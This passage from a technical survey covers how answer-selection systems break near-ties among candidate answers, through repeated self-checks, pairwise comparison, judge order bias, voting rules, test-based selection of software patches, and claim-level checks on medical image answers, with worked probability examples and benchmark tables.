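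Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's activations that corresponds to hedging and subtracted it, which reduced the bias against hedged answers in all five models without noticeably harming their general accuracy. The same approach failed for the bias toward agreement because it also lowered the scores of answers that correctly agreed with the user. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that applies only when an answer endorses a false belief. To use it on live requests, a system would have to recognize that the belief is false, and if it could do that reliably, it could filter out the answers that endorse the belief instead.

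## Gemini's repeated self-checking: comparing answers whose scores nearly tie

When candidates nearly tie, most of the rankers described so far return whichever scored highest, even if the gap is smaller than the scorer's error. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tests an alternative with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model checks each of its answers many times and, if the best scores are close, compares the top-scoring answers directly with each other.

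### The algorithm

One model does all the work, in four steps.

1. The model answers the question 200 times, at a temperature of 1.5 so that the answers vary.
2. It checks each answer 50 times. Every check ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the answer's score is the share of checks it passes.
3. The program keeps every answer that scores within 0.05 of the highest score. If only one remains, the program returns it.
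4. Otherwise, the model compares the remaining answers in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the program returns the answer that wins the most pairings.

In each check, the model rewrites the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then examines it line by line. Zhao and colleagues found that loose step-by-step working helps a model find an answer but is harder to check than a formal proof. On problems from the 2023 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without the rewriting, checks rejected 11% of correct answers and accepted 12% of wrong ones. With the rewriting, both rates were 7%.

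The paper also gives a narrower description of the comparison step, in which it starts only when the three highest-scoring answers are within 5% of one another and disagree on the final answer. Limiting the step to three answers keeps the number of comparisons low, since they form only three pairs and need 300 comparisons. Comparing 20 answers would involve 190 pairs and 19,000 comparisons, nearly twice the 10,000 checks in step 2.

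Some questions never reach step 4. On one 2024 AIME problem, the correct answer, 601, appeared only once in 200 attempts but scored 0.98, while the best wrong answer scored 0.76. A majority vote would have returned the answer 1, which appeared 124 times and never scored above 0.36.

Among questions with at least one correct candidate, Gemini's accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew, whereas with reward models, adding candidates can make the returned answer worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to larger sets being more likely to contain a correct answer that is also well argued and therefore easy to verify.

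### Gains and cost

The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. LiveBench is a public benchmark, and its reasoning questions are logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Questions | Single answer | Vote of 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
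| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, repeated checks alone did slightly worse than a vote, but adding the comparison step put the system ahead. The checks were too lenient there: the three highest-scoring candidates averaged nearly 90%, so their scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The comparison step added 10 correct answers on each of the first two benchmarks but only three and one on the others. Each result comes from a single run because of the expense, so the smallest gains could be luck. On MATH, 99% of questions had at least one correct candidate, but the system chose a wrong answer on about 28 of them.

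Each check uses 13,000 tokens, so the 10,000 checks for one question use about 130 million. That cost $650 at the prices of the time, not counting comparisons. A preliminary round of 10 checks per answer, which removed the worst candidates, cut the cost to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier reduced it to $12, but much of the benefit disappeared. That version got 456 questions right on MATH and 119 on LiveBench Math, about the same as a vote.

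### Why differences help locate errors

Language models often miss a mistake when they check a whole solution, but they recognize it more easily when given its location. A second solution with a different final answer can help locate the mistake. If the two solutions start the same way and one is right, the other must go wrong at or after the point where they diverge.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged in a circle if no two neighbors have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. Two candidate solutions both find that 7 must sit between 1 and 2, and that the other four numbers then have four possible orders. One keeps 7 in a fixed place and gets 8, while the other allows for all seven places and gets the correct answer, 56. The first solution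 looks sound on its own, but comparing the two shows that they differ by a factor of seven, so a verifier only has to decide whether rotations count. Four of the five verifiers chose 56.

Zhao and colleagues' prompts follow the same logic. The model reads both solutions line by line, lists where they disagree, traces each disagreement to its source and makes the best case for each side before it decides.

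Comparing two solutions can't expose an error they share, and a model that finds a disagreement can still misjudge which solution is right. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs from their experiments, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked other models to pick the correct one. GPT-4o chose correctly 43% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56% and o1-preview 85%, where guessing would give 50%. These are old models, but the wide range shows that a comparison step needs testing with the verifier that will run it.

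### How many checks a close score needs

Suppose the model would pass one answer in 80% of checks and another in 76%, if it could check them forever. With *n* independent checks each, the gap between their measured scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true pass rates. With 50 checks this is about 0.083, twice the true gap of 0.04. The worse answer therefore comes out ahead about 31% of the time, if a coin toss settles exact ties. Rates of 0.98 and 0.76, like the scores in the AIME example, would come out in the wrong order less than once in 1,000 times.

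Ranking the close pair correctly 95% of the time takes about 580 checks of each answer. That number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the scores, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

A margin of 0.05 is narrow. With 50 checks, it keeps only answers within two verdicts of the leader. If the two answers above were the only candidates, the same arithmetic shows that they would reach the comparison step about 41% of the time. In another 14% of cases, the worse answer would lead by three or more verdicts, and the program would discard the better one without comparing them. A wider margin would keep some of these better answers but require more comparisons.

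All of this assumes that the checks make independent mistakes and that the better answer has the higher pass rate. Suppose instead that the model misses a false step in the wrong answer in 80% of checks, and rejects an unusual but valid step in the right answer in 24%. The wrong answer then has a true pass rate of 0.80 and the right one 0.76. More checks would make the system more likely to choose the wrong answer, because repeating the checks doesn't remove an error they share.

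Repetition strengthens whatever tendency the verifier already has. When Zhao and colleagues asked each model about their difficult pairs five times and took the most common verdict, o1-preview improved from 85% to 92%, but GPT-4o fell from 43% to 35%.

### The order of presentation

A verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports reversals on 56% of pairs for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 79% for GPT-4o-mini on another, although some models reversed less often.

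Scoring each answer separately doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored answers against written criteria, and the order of those criteria changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge.

The order in which two candidates are presented matters most when they are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by readability. When the two texts swapped places, five of the six models kept the same verdict on 90% to 97% of the pairs that teachers had ranked furthest apart, but on only 57% to 73% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that a reversal on a close pair amounts to a tie and does little harm when the aim is to rank a large collection. That argument does not apply to a tie-breaking step,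 which compares only close pairs.

The direction of the bias can change too. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it favored whichever text came first 97% of the time on the school texts but 3% of the time on a set of student essays. A developer therefore can't measure the bias once and use that figure to correct for it on every dataset.

The usual remedy is to compare the two answers in both orders and keep the verdict only if the two comparisons agree. When they disagree, Guan and Du's program chooses an answer at random. The random choice prevents the order from deciding the result, but it adds no information about which answer is better.

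*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) also compares the top two candidates in both orders, and it divides the criteria into two groups. Requirements for correctness, such as meeting a program's specification, determine the main score. Softer criteria, which the model writes for each problem, count only when the main scores are nearly equal. They therefore can't outweigh a clear difference in the main score, whereas LaMDA's weighted sum could rank a livelier reply above a more sensible one.

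### Different criteria, tournaments and finer scores

If repeated comparisons share their errors, asking the judge a different question should help more than repeating the same one. Guan and Du tested this by generating eight candidates per problem with GPT-5.2 and comparing them in a knockout tournament, with GPT-5-mini judging every match. In the full version, five verifiers decided each match by majority vote, each using different criteria or methods, such as domain knowledge or a search for mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME problems, on HMMT, a harder mathematics competition, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

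| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| One general comparison per match | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 |
| Five general comparisons per match | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| Five verifiers, each answer judged alone | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
| Five verifiers, answers compared | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 |

Repeating the general comparison five times gained 1 to 3 points, while replacing the repeats with five different verifiers gained 4 to 13. Varying the criteria also mattered more than comparing answers in pairs, since judging each answer alone by the verifiers' five criteria beat five general comparisons on all three tests.

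Guan and Du tried random brackets, double elimination, and pairing candidates with similar records, and the results differed by only a few points. The accuracy of each match matters more than the format. A correct answer beat an incorrect one in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the test and the models. If only one of the eight candidates is correct, it has to win three matches in a row. At those rates, and if the matches are independent, it succeeds between 48% and 79% of the time.

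Some ties exist only because the scoring scale is coarse. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a judge giving whole-number scores tied in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They replaced each score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that gives similar probabilities to 7 and 8 might then score one attempt 7.4 and another 7.6, rather than giving both a whole number. Accuracy at picking the successful attempt rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. The improvement is useful but modest because, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge, a finer scale gives the judge no new information.

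They also propose a way to run fewer comparisons. The program arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbors, so each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second. It then compares every candidate with the few leaders. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

Using a better model to judge candidates can help more than using a better rule for choosing among them. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a small agent propose eight possible actions at each step of a task and choose one before acting. The agent completed 50.0% of tasks without this procedure, 51.0% when it chose from the whole list and 54.8% when it compared all 28 pairs. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the list instead, the agent completed 68.0%. Comparing pairs also generated about 200 times as much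 text as choosing from the list.

### Voting and tied votes

Majority voting works without a verifier but requires a rule for breaking ties. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions about long videos, and a program counted the votes from repeated samples. The votes tied on 4.0% of questions in one benchmark and 6.3% in another, Video-Holmes. The program broke ties by choosing the option that had appeared first. Choosing the alphabetically first or last option instead changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

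Choosing the earliest answer in a tie is effectively random, because the order of independent samples carries no information, but anyone who reruns the count gets the same result. Choosing alphabetically is riskier, since the correct options may not be evenly spread among the letters.

On Video-Holmes, with eight samples, the vote picked the correct answer on 58.9% of questions, while at least one sample was correct on 78.8%. Even a perfect rule for breaking ties would have closed little of this 20-point gap, since the best and worst possible rules differed by only about 4 points. Most of the gap came from questions where a wrong answer won outright.

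Verifiers recovered only part of the gap. The best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0% after watching the video, while a weak one, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 7 points below the vote. When Phi-3.5-Vision replied with only a letter, it chose the first option 7 to 32 points more often than that option was correct. A developer who uses a weak verifier to settle ties may therefore be favoring the first option unintentionally.

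### When many answers are valid

Voting relies on correct answers agreeing. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about cause and effect for which they don't always agree. To estimate whether a drug works, for example, a researcher has to adjust for factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome. Several sets of factors may be sufficient, so a question that asks for any one sufficient set may have several right answers.

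Suppose 60% of a model's samples are valid but divide evenly among four different answers, and the other 40% all give the same invalid answer. Each valid answer gets 15% of the vote, so the invalid one wins, and more samples only make its victory more certain. In general, if a share *ρ* of samples is valid and divides evenly among *M* answers, while the rest agree on one invalid answer, the invalid answer wins in the long run whenever

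$$M > \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With *ρ* = 0.6, an invalid answer can win the vote if the valid samples are split between just two answers, even though at least one of eight samples is valid more than 99.9% of the time.

An invalid answer was the sole winner of the vote in 39% of the 576 candidate sets that contained a valid one. Vaidya and colleagues instead used a program that tests each candidate against the mathematical rules for a valid adjustment. On the same questions, with eight candidates each, the program chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting and for a reward model. A judge model with 72 billion parameters did no better than voting.

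The comparison favors the program, because the same rules determined which answers counted as correct. But a similar check worked on logic puzzles with only one solution. On puzzles with three people, testing the logic of each candidate answer raised accuracy from 50% to 77%.

The program often gave several candidates the same top score and returned the earliest. When Vaidya and colleagues reran the selection and chose the worst candidate in every tie, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for seven of the eight models. The tie rule hardly mattered because the tied candidates were usually all valid or all invalid.

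### Two kinds of near-equality

Close scores, such as 0.84 and 0.82, can mean that one answer is right and the scorer can't separate it from the others, or that all the answers are acceptable. The scores look the same in both cases, but the system should respond differently to each.

When only one answer is right, the system needs more information. It can compare the answers directly, apply different criteria, use a stronger verifier or look for new evidence, such as a software test that gives different results for the candidates. If two conflicting answers still seem equally good, neither is more than about 50% likely to be right. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the system should then abstain if a wrong answer loses more points than a right one gains. It could also show the user both answers and explain where they disagree.

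When all the answers are acceptable, further checking can't identify a single right one. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in another city, and the candidate answers are all accurate and sensible, but half emphasize the career and half emphasize being near family. The ranker's choice then affects which values the advice reflects. Zhao and colleagues' method would be a poor fit here because its checking prompt states that the question has exactly one correct answer, so the model would look for a decisive error that may not exist.

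A slight bias in the ranker can have a large effect on such questions. Suppose there are 16 equally good answers, half of which emphasize the career, and the ranker scores those eight higher on average by one standard deviation of the random error in its scores. The top-scoring answer will then emphasize the career about 88% of the time, compared with 50% if the answer were chosen at random. Each user sees only one answer, so they would have no way to notice the difference.

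Guan and Du show that a developer can easily shift this kind of choice on purpose. They added a verifier that favored shorter solutions and gave its vote three times the usual weight. The chosen AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and the system solved at most three fewer problems in any test on the two mathematics competitions. In chess, a verifier that favored aggressive play made the system choose 36% to 42% more checks and captures. Anyone who reads written criteria like these can see the preference, but even a reward model's developer may not know which answers it favors.

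If the user has stated a preference, the system should follow it. Otherwise, choosing at random preserves the variety of the candidates, although the generator's training already shaped that variety. A fixed rule gives similar users similar advice, which may matter more in a medical service than in a writing assistant.

A system can tell the two situations apart by testing whether the candidates contradict each other. Two different birthdays for the same person can't both be right, but two different sets of factors can both be valid adjustments. Many candidates differ in both ways. For example, two answers about a medicine might give different doses and also differ in how reassuring they sound. The system has to settle the dose before it considers the tone, because a ranker that weighs them together could choose an answer with the wrong dose because its wording is kinder.

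## Software patches and medical images: choosing checks that separate the survivors

When two candidates nearly tie, a new test can reveal a difference that rereading them would miss. Software suits this approach because a computer can run each candidate and record what it does. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs software faults and writes new tests to tell its best repairs apart.

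They tried it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 user-reported faults in popular open-source Python projects. A patch (edits meant to repair the fault) counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which the system cannot access.

### Ten patches and ten tests

A cheap model first reads every Python file in the project and picks out the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, then writes a test script that tries to reproduce the fault, and then a patch. It runs the test with and without the patch and revises both the test and the patch. A good test fails on the original code and passes on the repaired code. The system does this ten times independently, producing ten patches and ten tests.

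It then runs every test on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most tests, preferring shorter patches in a tie. Claude reads these three and writes a new test meant to separate them. After seeing the results, Claude either picks a patch or writes another test.

The new tests matter because the original ten check only for the reported fault. Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty list. One patch makes it return zero, and another makes it return a warning that the rest of the program can handle. Both patches pass a test that checks only for a crash, but a test that checks the returned value would separate them.

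### How much of the gap each stage recovered

For 69.8% of the faults, at least one of the ten patches was correct. A patch chosen at random was correct 45.8% of the time, so selection could improve on random choice by at most 24 percentage points. The table shows how much of that gap each method recovered.

| Selection method | Faults solved | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% | 0% |
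| Claude picks from all ten patches | 52.0% | 26% |
| Vote by the ten tests | 53.0% | 30% |
| Vote leaves three, Claude picks | 55.6% | 41% |
| Vote leaves three, Claude writes new tests and picks | 57.4% | 48% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 69.8% | 100% |

Claude did worse than the vote when choosing from all ten patches, but better when choosing from the three the vote had kept. The new tests added another 1.8 points, or nine faults, a gain small enough that luck could explain part of it.

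On 62 faults, the system had a correct patch among its candidates but returned a wrong one. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which released CodeMonkeys, points out that better selection could raise the score considerably without changing the patches. Selection cost $132 of the roughly $2,290 spent on the whole benchmark, while adding one more patch and test for every fault cost about $180 in total.

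Ehrlich and colleagues also pooled their final patches with those of four leading systems. Coverage rose to 80.8%, and the selection stage chose a correct patch for 66.2% of faults, compared with 62.8% for the best single system. A random choice from this pool would have solved 60.9%, so selection recovered only 27% of the gap between random choice and coverage. The researchers skipped the test vote because there were only five patches per fault. The patches were probably also harder to tell apart, since CodeMonkeys had already filtered its own and the other systems had submitted theirs as finished answers.

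### Tests that share a patch's mistake

A model that misdiagnoses a bug may write a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes. If several attempts make the same mistake, their patches will also pass each other's tests. *EGSS* (2026) warns that this kind of agreement can lead a vote among patches to select a plausible but wrong fix. *B4 Towards Optimal Assessment of Plausible Code Solutions with Plausible Tests* treats the choice as a probability problem, using the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about both the programs and the tests.

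*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, uses Qwen3.5-27B on the same 500 faults. Eight independent runs each produce a patch and two kinds of test, one for the reported fault and one for features that already worked. The system runs each set of tests on every patch. Tests of existing features count for 70% of the score because the team considers silently breaking working code the more serious mistake.

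In the team's internal grading, this method solved 376 faults, compared with about 338 for a random choice. Scoring each patch only by its own run's tests solved 346, so those tests helped little. Taking the first patch in a list ordered by size, presumably shortest first, solved 362 without running any tests. The other runs' tests were useful, but patch length alone would have given more than half of the gain over a random choice.

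In the official grading, Kozuchi fixed 374 faults, or 74.8%, and coverage was 81.6%. Kozuchi therefore recovered about half of the gap between random choice and coverage, as CodeMonkeys had. All eight patches were correct for 234 faults and none were for 92, so selection could affect only the other 174. A random choice would have picked a correct patch for about 60% of those, and Kozuchi picked one for about 80%.

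Kozuchi selected a patch for 495 faults. For 304 of them, two or more different patches tied for the best score, and Kozuchi returned the shortest. Many of these ties were probably harmless because all the tied patches were correct. In the other ties, the existing tests could not distinguish a correct patch from an incorrect one, and Kozuchi has no stage that writes new tests to do so.

### Grouping programs by behavior

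An earlier system used new inputs to find out which programs really differed. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a model for programming contests that generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. A filter ran each program on the examples in the problem statement and removed about 99% of them. No program passed on about one problem in ten, but thousands passed on many others.

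A second model then generated more inputs. AlphaCode ran the surviving programs on them and grouped those whose outputs matched. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, so it didn't waste submissions on programs that differed only in their text. The generated inputs didn't need known correct answers, and even an invalid input could reveal a difference between programs.

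Grouping helped only when there were many programs. For a version of the model with about a billion parameters, it made no clear difference with 1,000 programs per problem (12.2% solved with grouping, 12.4% without). With a million programs per problem, it raised the share solved from 24.2% to 28.4%.

Starting with the largest group may work because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones fail in different ways. Like semantic entropy, this method can fail when many candidates share a mistake.

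Grouping shows that two programs differ but not which one is right. For each pair of groups, *S∗* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has a model write inputs on which a program from one should disagree with a program from the other. It then runs both programs, and the model uses the actual outputs to decide which is better. An ordinary test would require the model to predict the correct output in advance, and a wrong prediction would make correct programs fail.

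Averaged over four models, this method solved 57.5% of a set of contest problems. Choosing by ordinary generated tests solved 55.3%, and having a model compare the programs without running them solved 55.7%. Using only the examples in the problem statement solved 53.8%. The paper gives 53.1% as the average for generated tests and concludes that they did not help, but its results for the individual models average 55.3%.

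### Checking single claims about an image

A computer can't test a description of a medical scan by running it, but it may be able to check parts of the description. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose choosing among candidate answers by checking individual claims. Best-of-Evidence uses the results only to rank the candidates, whereas the cardiology system rewrote faulty claims.

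The program first lists the claims in the candidates, merging those that mean the same thing. It then builds a table with +1 where a candidate asserts a claim, −1 where it denies the claim, and 0 where it takes no position. One check can therefore raise some candidates and lower others.

For example, suppose a model gives three answers about a chest image, all identifying it as a CT scan. Answer A reports a mass in the left lung, answer B reports a mass in the right lung, and answer C reports fluid, not a mass, in the right lung. Before any checks, their chances of being correct are 45%, 35% and 10%, with a 10% chance that all three are wrong.

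| Claim | A | B | C | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image is a CT scan | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The abnormality is in the left lung | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.35 |
| The abnormality is a mass | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.10 |

The last column is the expected increase in the chance of returning a correct answer. If $\mu_i$ is candidate *i*'s current chance of being correct, and $\mu_i(o)$ is its chance after result *o*, the value of a check is

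$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_i \mu_i(o)\right]-\max_i \mu_i.$$

A stays ranked first if a check confirms the left lung, and B moves to first if the check finds the right lung. The system then answers correctly whenever either A or B is correct, which raises its accuracy from 45% to 80%. Checking for a mass raises accuracy only to 55%, with A staying first if there is a mass and C moving to first if there isn't.

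Checking whether the image is a CT scan doesn't help choose between the answers, because all three include that claim. Suppose the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Confirming it would raise A's chance of being correct to about 47%, B's to 37% and C's to 11%, and rejecting it would reduce all three to zero. Neither result gives a reason to switch from A. A's average chance after the check, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 45%, so the value of the check is zero.

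Checks also use resources, so the program chooses the one with the highest value per unit of resources. If checking for a mass takes 1 unit and checking the side takes 4, the values per unit are 0.10 and about 0.09. The program would check for a mass first, even though knowing the side would help more. It repeats the calculation after each result and stops when it runs out of budget or no remaining check is worth the resources.

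Checking shared claims can save a lot of work when those claims divide the candidates evenly, though this is rare in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 64 candidates that cover every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions. Six perfect checks of single claims identify the correct candidate, whereas checking whole candidates one at a time would take 60 checks for a 95% chance of success.

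### Reliability and the score update

A check can change the current choice only if it is reliable enough. Suppose the check of which lung is affected gives the correct result with probability *r*. If it reports the right lung, B overtakes A only when 0.35*r* exceeds 0.45(1 − *r*), so *r* must be above about 56%. The table shows the check's value at different levels of reliability.

| Reliability of the check | Value |
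|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.11 |
| 55% | 0 |

A check that is right 55% of the time provides some information, but not enough to change the decision, so the system would return A whatever the result.

In practice, Best-of-Evidence does not know these probabilities. It starts with scores based on how often each answer appeared among the candidates. It then gives each type of check a number *κ*, equal to

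$$\frac12+\frac12\left[P(\text{correct}\mid\text{supported})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{contradicted})\right],$$

where the probabilities refer to the candidate answers that the check supports or contradicts. If 60% of the supported answers are correct and 40% of the contradicted ones are, *κ* is 0.6. A value of 0.5 means that the result is no guide to which answer is correct.

If a result supports a candidate with score *s*, the new score *s*′ satisfies

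$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+\ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

If the result contradicts the candidate, the program subtracts the last term instead. A candidate that takes no position keeps its score.

Suppose A and B start with scores of 0.45 and 0.35, and the check reports the right lung. With *κ* = 0.624, the scores become 0.33 and 0.47, and the system switches to B. With *κ* = 0.539, they become 0.41 and 0.39, and the system stays with A. Both *κ* values come from checks that Zhang and colleagues used on one of their medical test sets.

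This practical version can also assign value to a useless check, because it estimates each result's probability from the average over the whole dataset, not from the image in question. Suppose checks of this type confirm the claim 90% of the time, with *κ* = 0.624. Checking whether the image is a CT scan would raise A's score to 0.58 or lower it to 0.33, for an average of 0.55. The formula counts the increase from 0.45 as a gain of 0.10, even though A ranks first either way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not an exact expected value.

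### Results on four medical test sets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions about medical images. Qwen3-VL-30B generated 16 candidate answers for each question, and the larger Qwen3-VL-235B judged claims. On three of the question sets, the program broke each answer into five parts: the type of image, the body region, the view, the main finding and one other detail. A check against a fixed vocabulary or other stored information used 1 unit of the checking budget, a model's judgment of a claim used 4, and a model's judgment of a whole answer used 8. The budget was 16 units in the main results.

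VQA-Med contains questions about radiology images, PathVQA about pathology images, and PMC-VQA about figures from medical papers. MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level questions with five options. The rescue rate is how often Best-of-Evidence chose a correct answer on questions that the majority vote got wrong.

| Test set | Questions | Coverage | Majority vote | Best-of-Evidence | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
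| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 4.4% |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 61.5% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 3.0% |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 65.1% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 3.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 64.7% | 33.4% | 33.8% | 1.5% |

The method closed only 1% to 2% of the gap between the majority vote and coverage. In CodeMonkeys, having Claude choose using new tests closed 26% of the gap that remained after the test vote.

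The rescue rates look better than the overall gains because they leave out the correct answers that Best-of-Evidence made wrong. On VQA-Med, it corrected 38 answers and spoiled 32. The corresponding counts were 208 and 165 on PathVQA, 240 and 182 on PMC-VQA, and 20 and 12 on MedXpertQA-MM. Only the overall gains on PathVQA and PMC-VQA were statistically distinguishable from zero.

There is also little evidence that the rule for choosing checks helped. Zhang and colleagues compared it with checking claims at random. Their rule did clearly better only on VQA-Med, by 1.1 points, but random checks had done worse there than the majority vote. Unlike the random method, their program could also request judgments of whole answers. When they removed that option on MedXpertQA-MM, its lead over random checks fell from seven questions to three.

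### Why the checks rarely helped

Most checks of single claims did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When the larger model judged a claim from the whole image, *κ* was between 0.502 and 0.539 on the four sets. At 0.539, the answers the model supported were correct only about 8 percentage points more often than those it contradicted, and at 0.502 the difference was less than half a point.

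*κ* can be low even when the model judges the claims well. If nearly every candidate correctly says that an image is a CT scan, a perfect check of that claim will support right and wrong answers alike. The results do not show how much of the low *κ* came from wrong judgments and how much from checking claims the candidates agreed on.

On PathVQA, part of the problem was the choice of claims. Zhang and colleagues had designed the five parts for radiology, and many pathology images have no view or plane to identify. Two of the vocabulary checks had *κ* values of 0.31 and 0.275, so the answers they supported were correct less often than those they contradicted. The program reverses the effect of these checks' results. The researchers estimated *κ* from the test questions, so the reversal fits those questions but may not work on new images.

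The model's judgment of a whole answer had the highest *κ* on all four sets, between 0.608 and 0.715. This is a problem for a method designed for cases where nobody can reliably check whole answers. On the three sets with free-form answers, this *κ* may be too high, because a model of the same size also helped decide which answers were correct. But MedXpertQA-MM has fixed options and needs no such judge, and the whole-answer check still had the highest *κ* there, at 0.642.

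Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any set of checks can achieve. Under a technical assumption about how the candidates' correctness varies, checks can raise the chance of returning a correct answer by at most

$$\sqrt{I/2},$$

where *I* measures how much the results reveal about which candidates are correct, beyond what the system already knew. If *I* is 0.02, the improvement can't exceed 10 percentage points, however cleverly the system uses the results. A check that is unreliable on the point in dispute adds little to *I*, and a check of something the system already knows adds nothing.

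### When no candidate is right

If none of the candidates is correct, even perfect checks can't select a right answer, and only new or rewritten candidates can solve the problem. The majority vote was wrong on 1,333 of the MedXpertQA-MM questions, and on 706 of these, none of the 16 candidates was correct. Best-of-Evidence corrected 20 of the other 627. CodeMonkeys had no correct patch for 151 of its 500 faults, and Kozuchi had none for 92.

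High coverage can also be misleading on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among five options would hit the correct one at least once in 16 tries about 97% of the time. Some of the correct candidates on MedXpertQA-MM were therefore probably lucky guesses, perhaps with wrong descriptions of the image. Checking the claims in such an answer could lower its score even though its final choice is right.

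Checking a claim that all the candidates share becomes useful if the system is allowed to abstain. Suppose the best answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and a correct answer gains one point while a wrong one loses one. Always answering then earns 0.2 points on average. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that a claim shared by every candidate is false, which would make them all wrong. If a perfect check lets the system abstain in those cases, it is right 60% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so its average score rises to 0.5. Best-of-Evidence always returns a candidate, so it cannot use a check this way.
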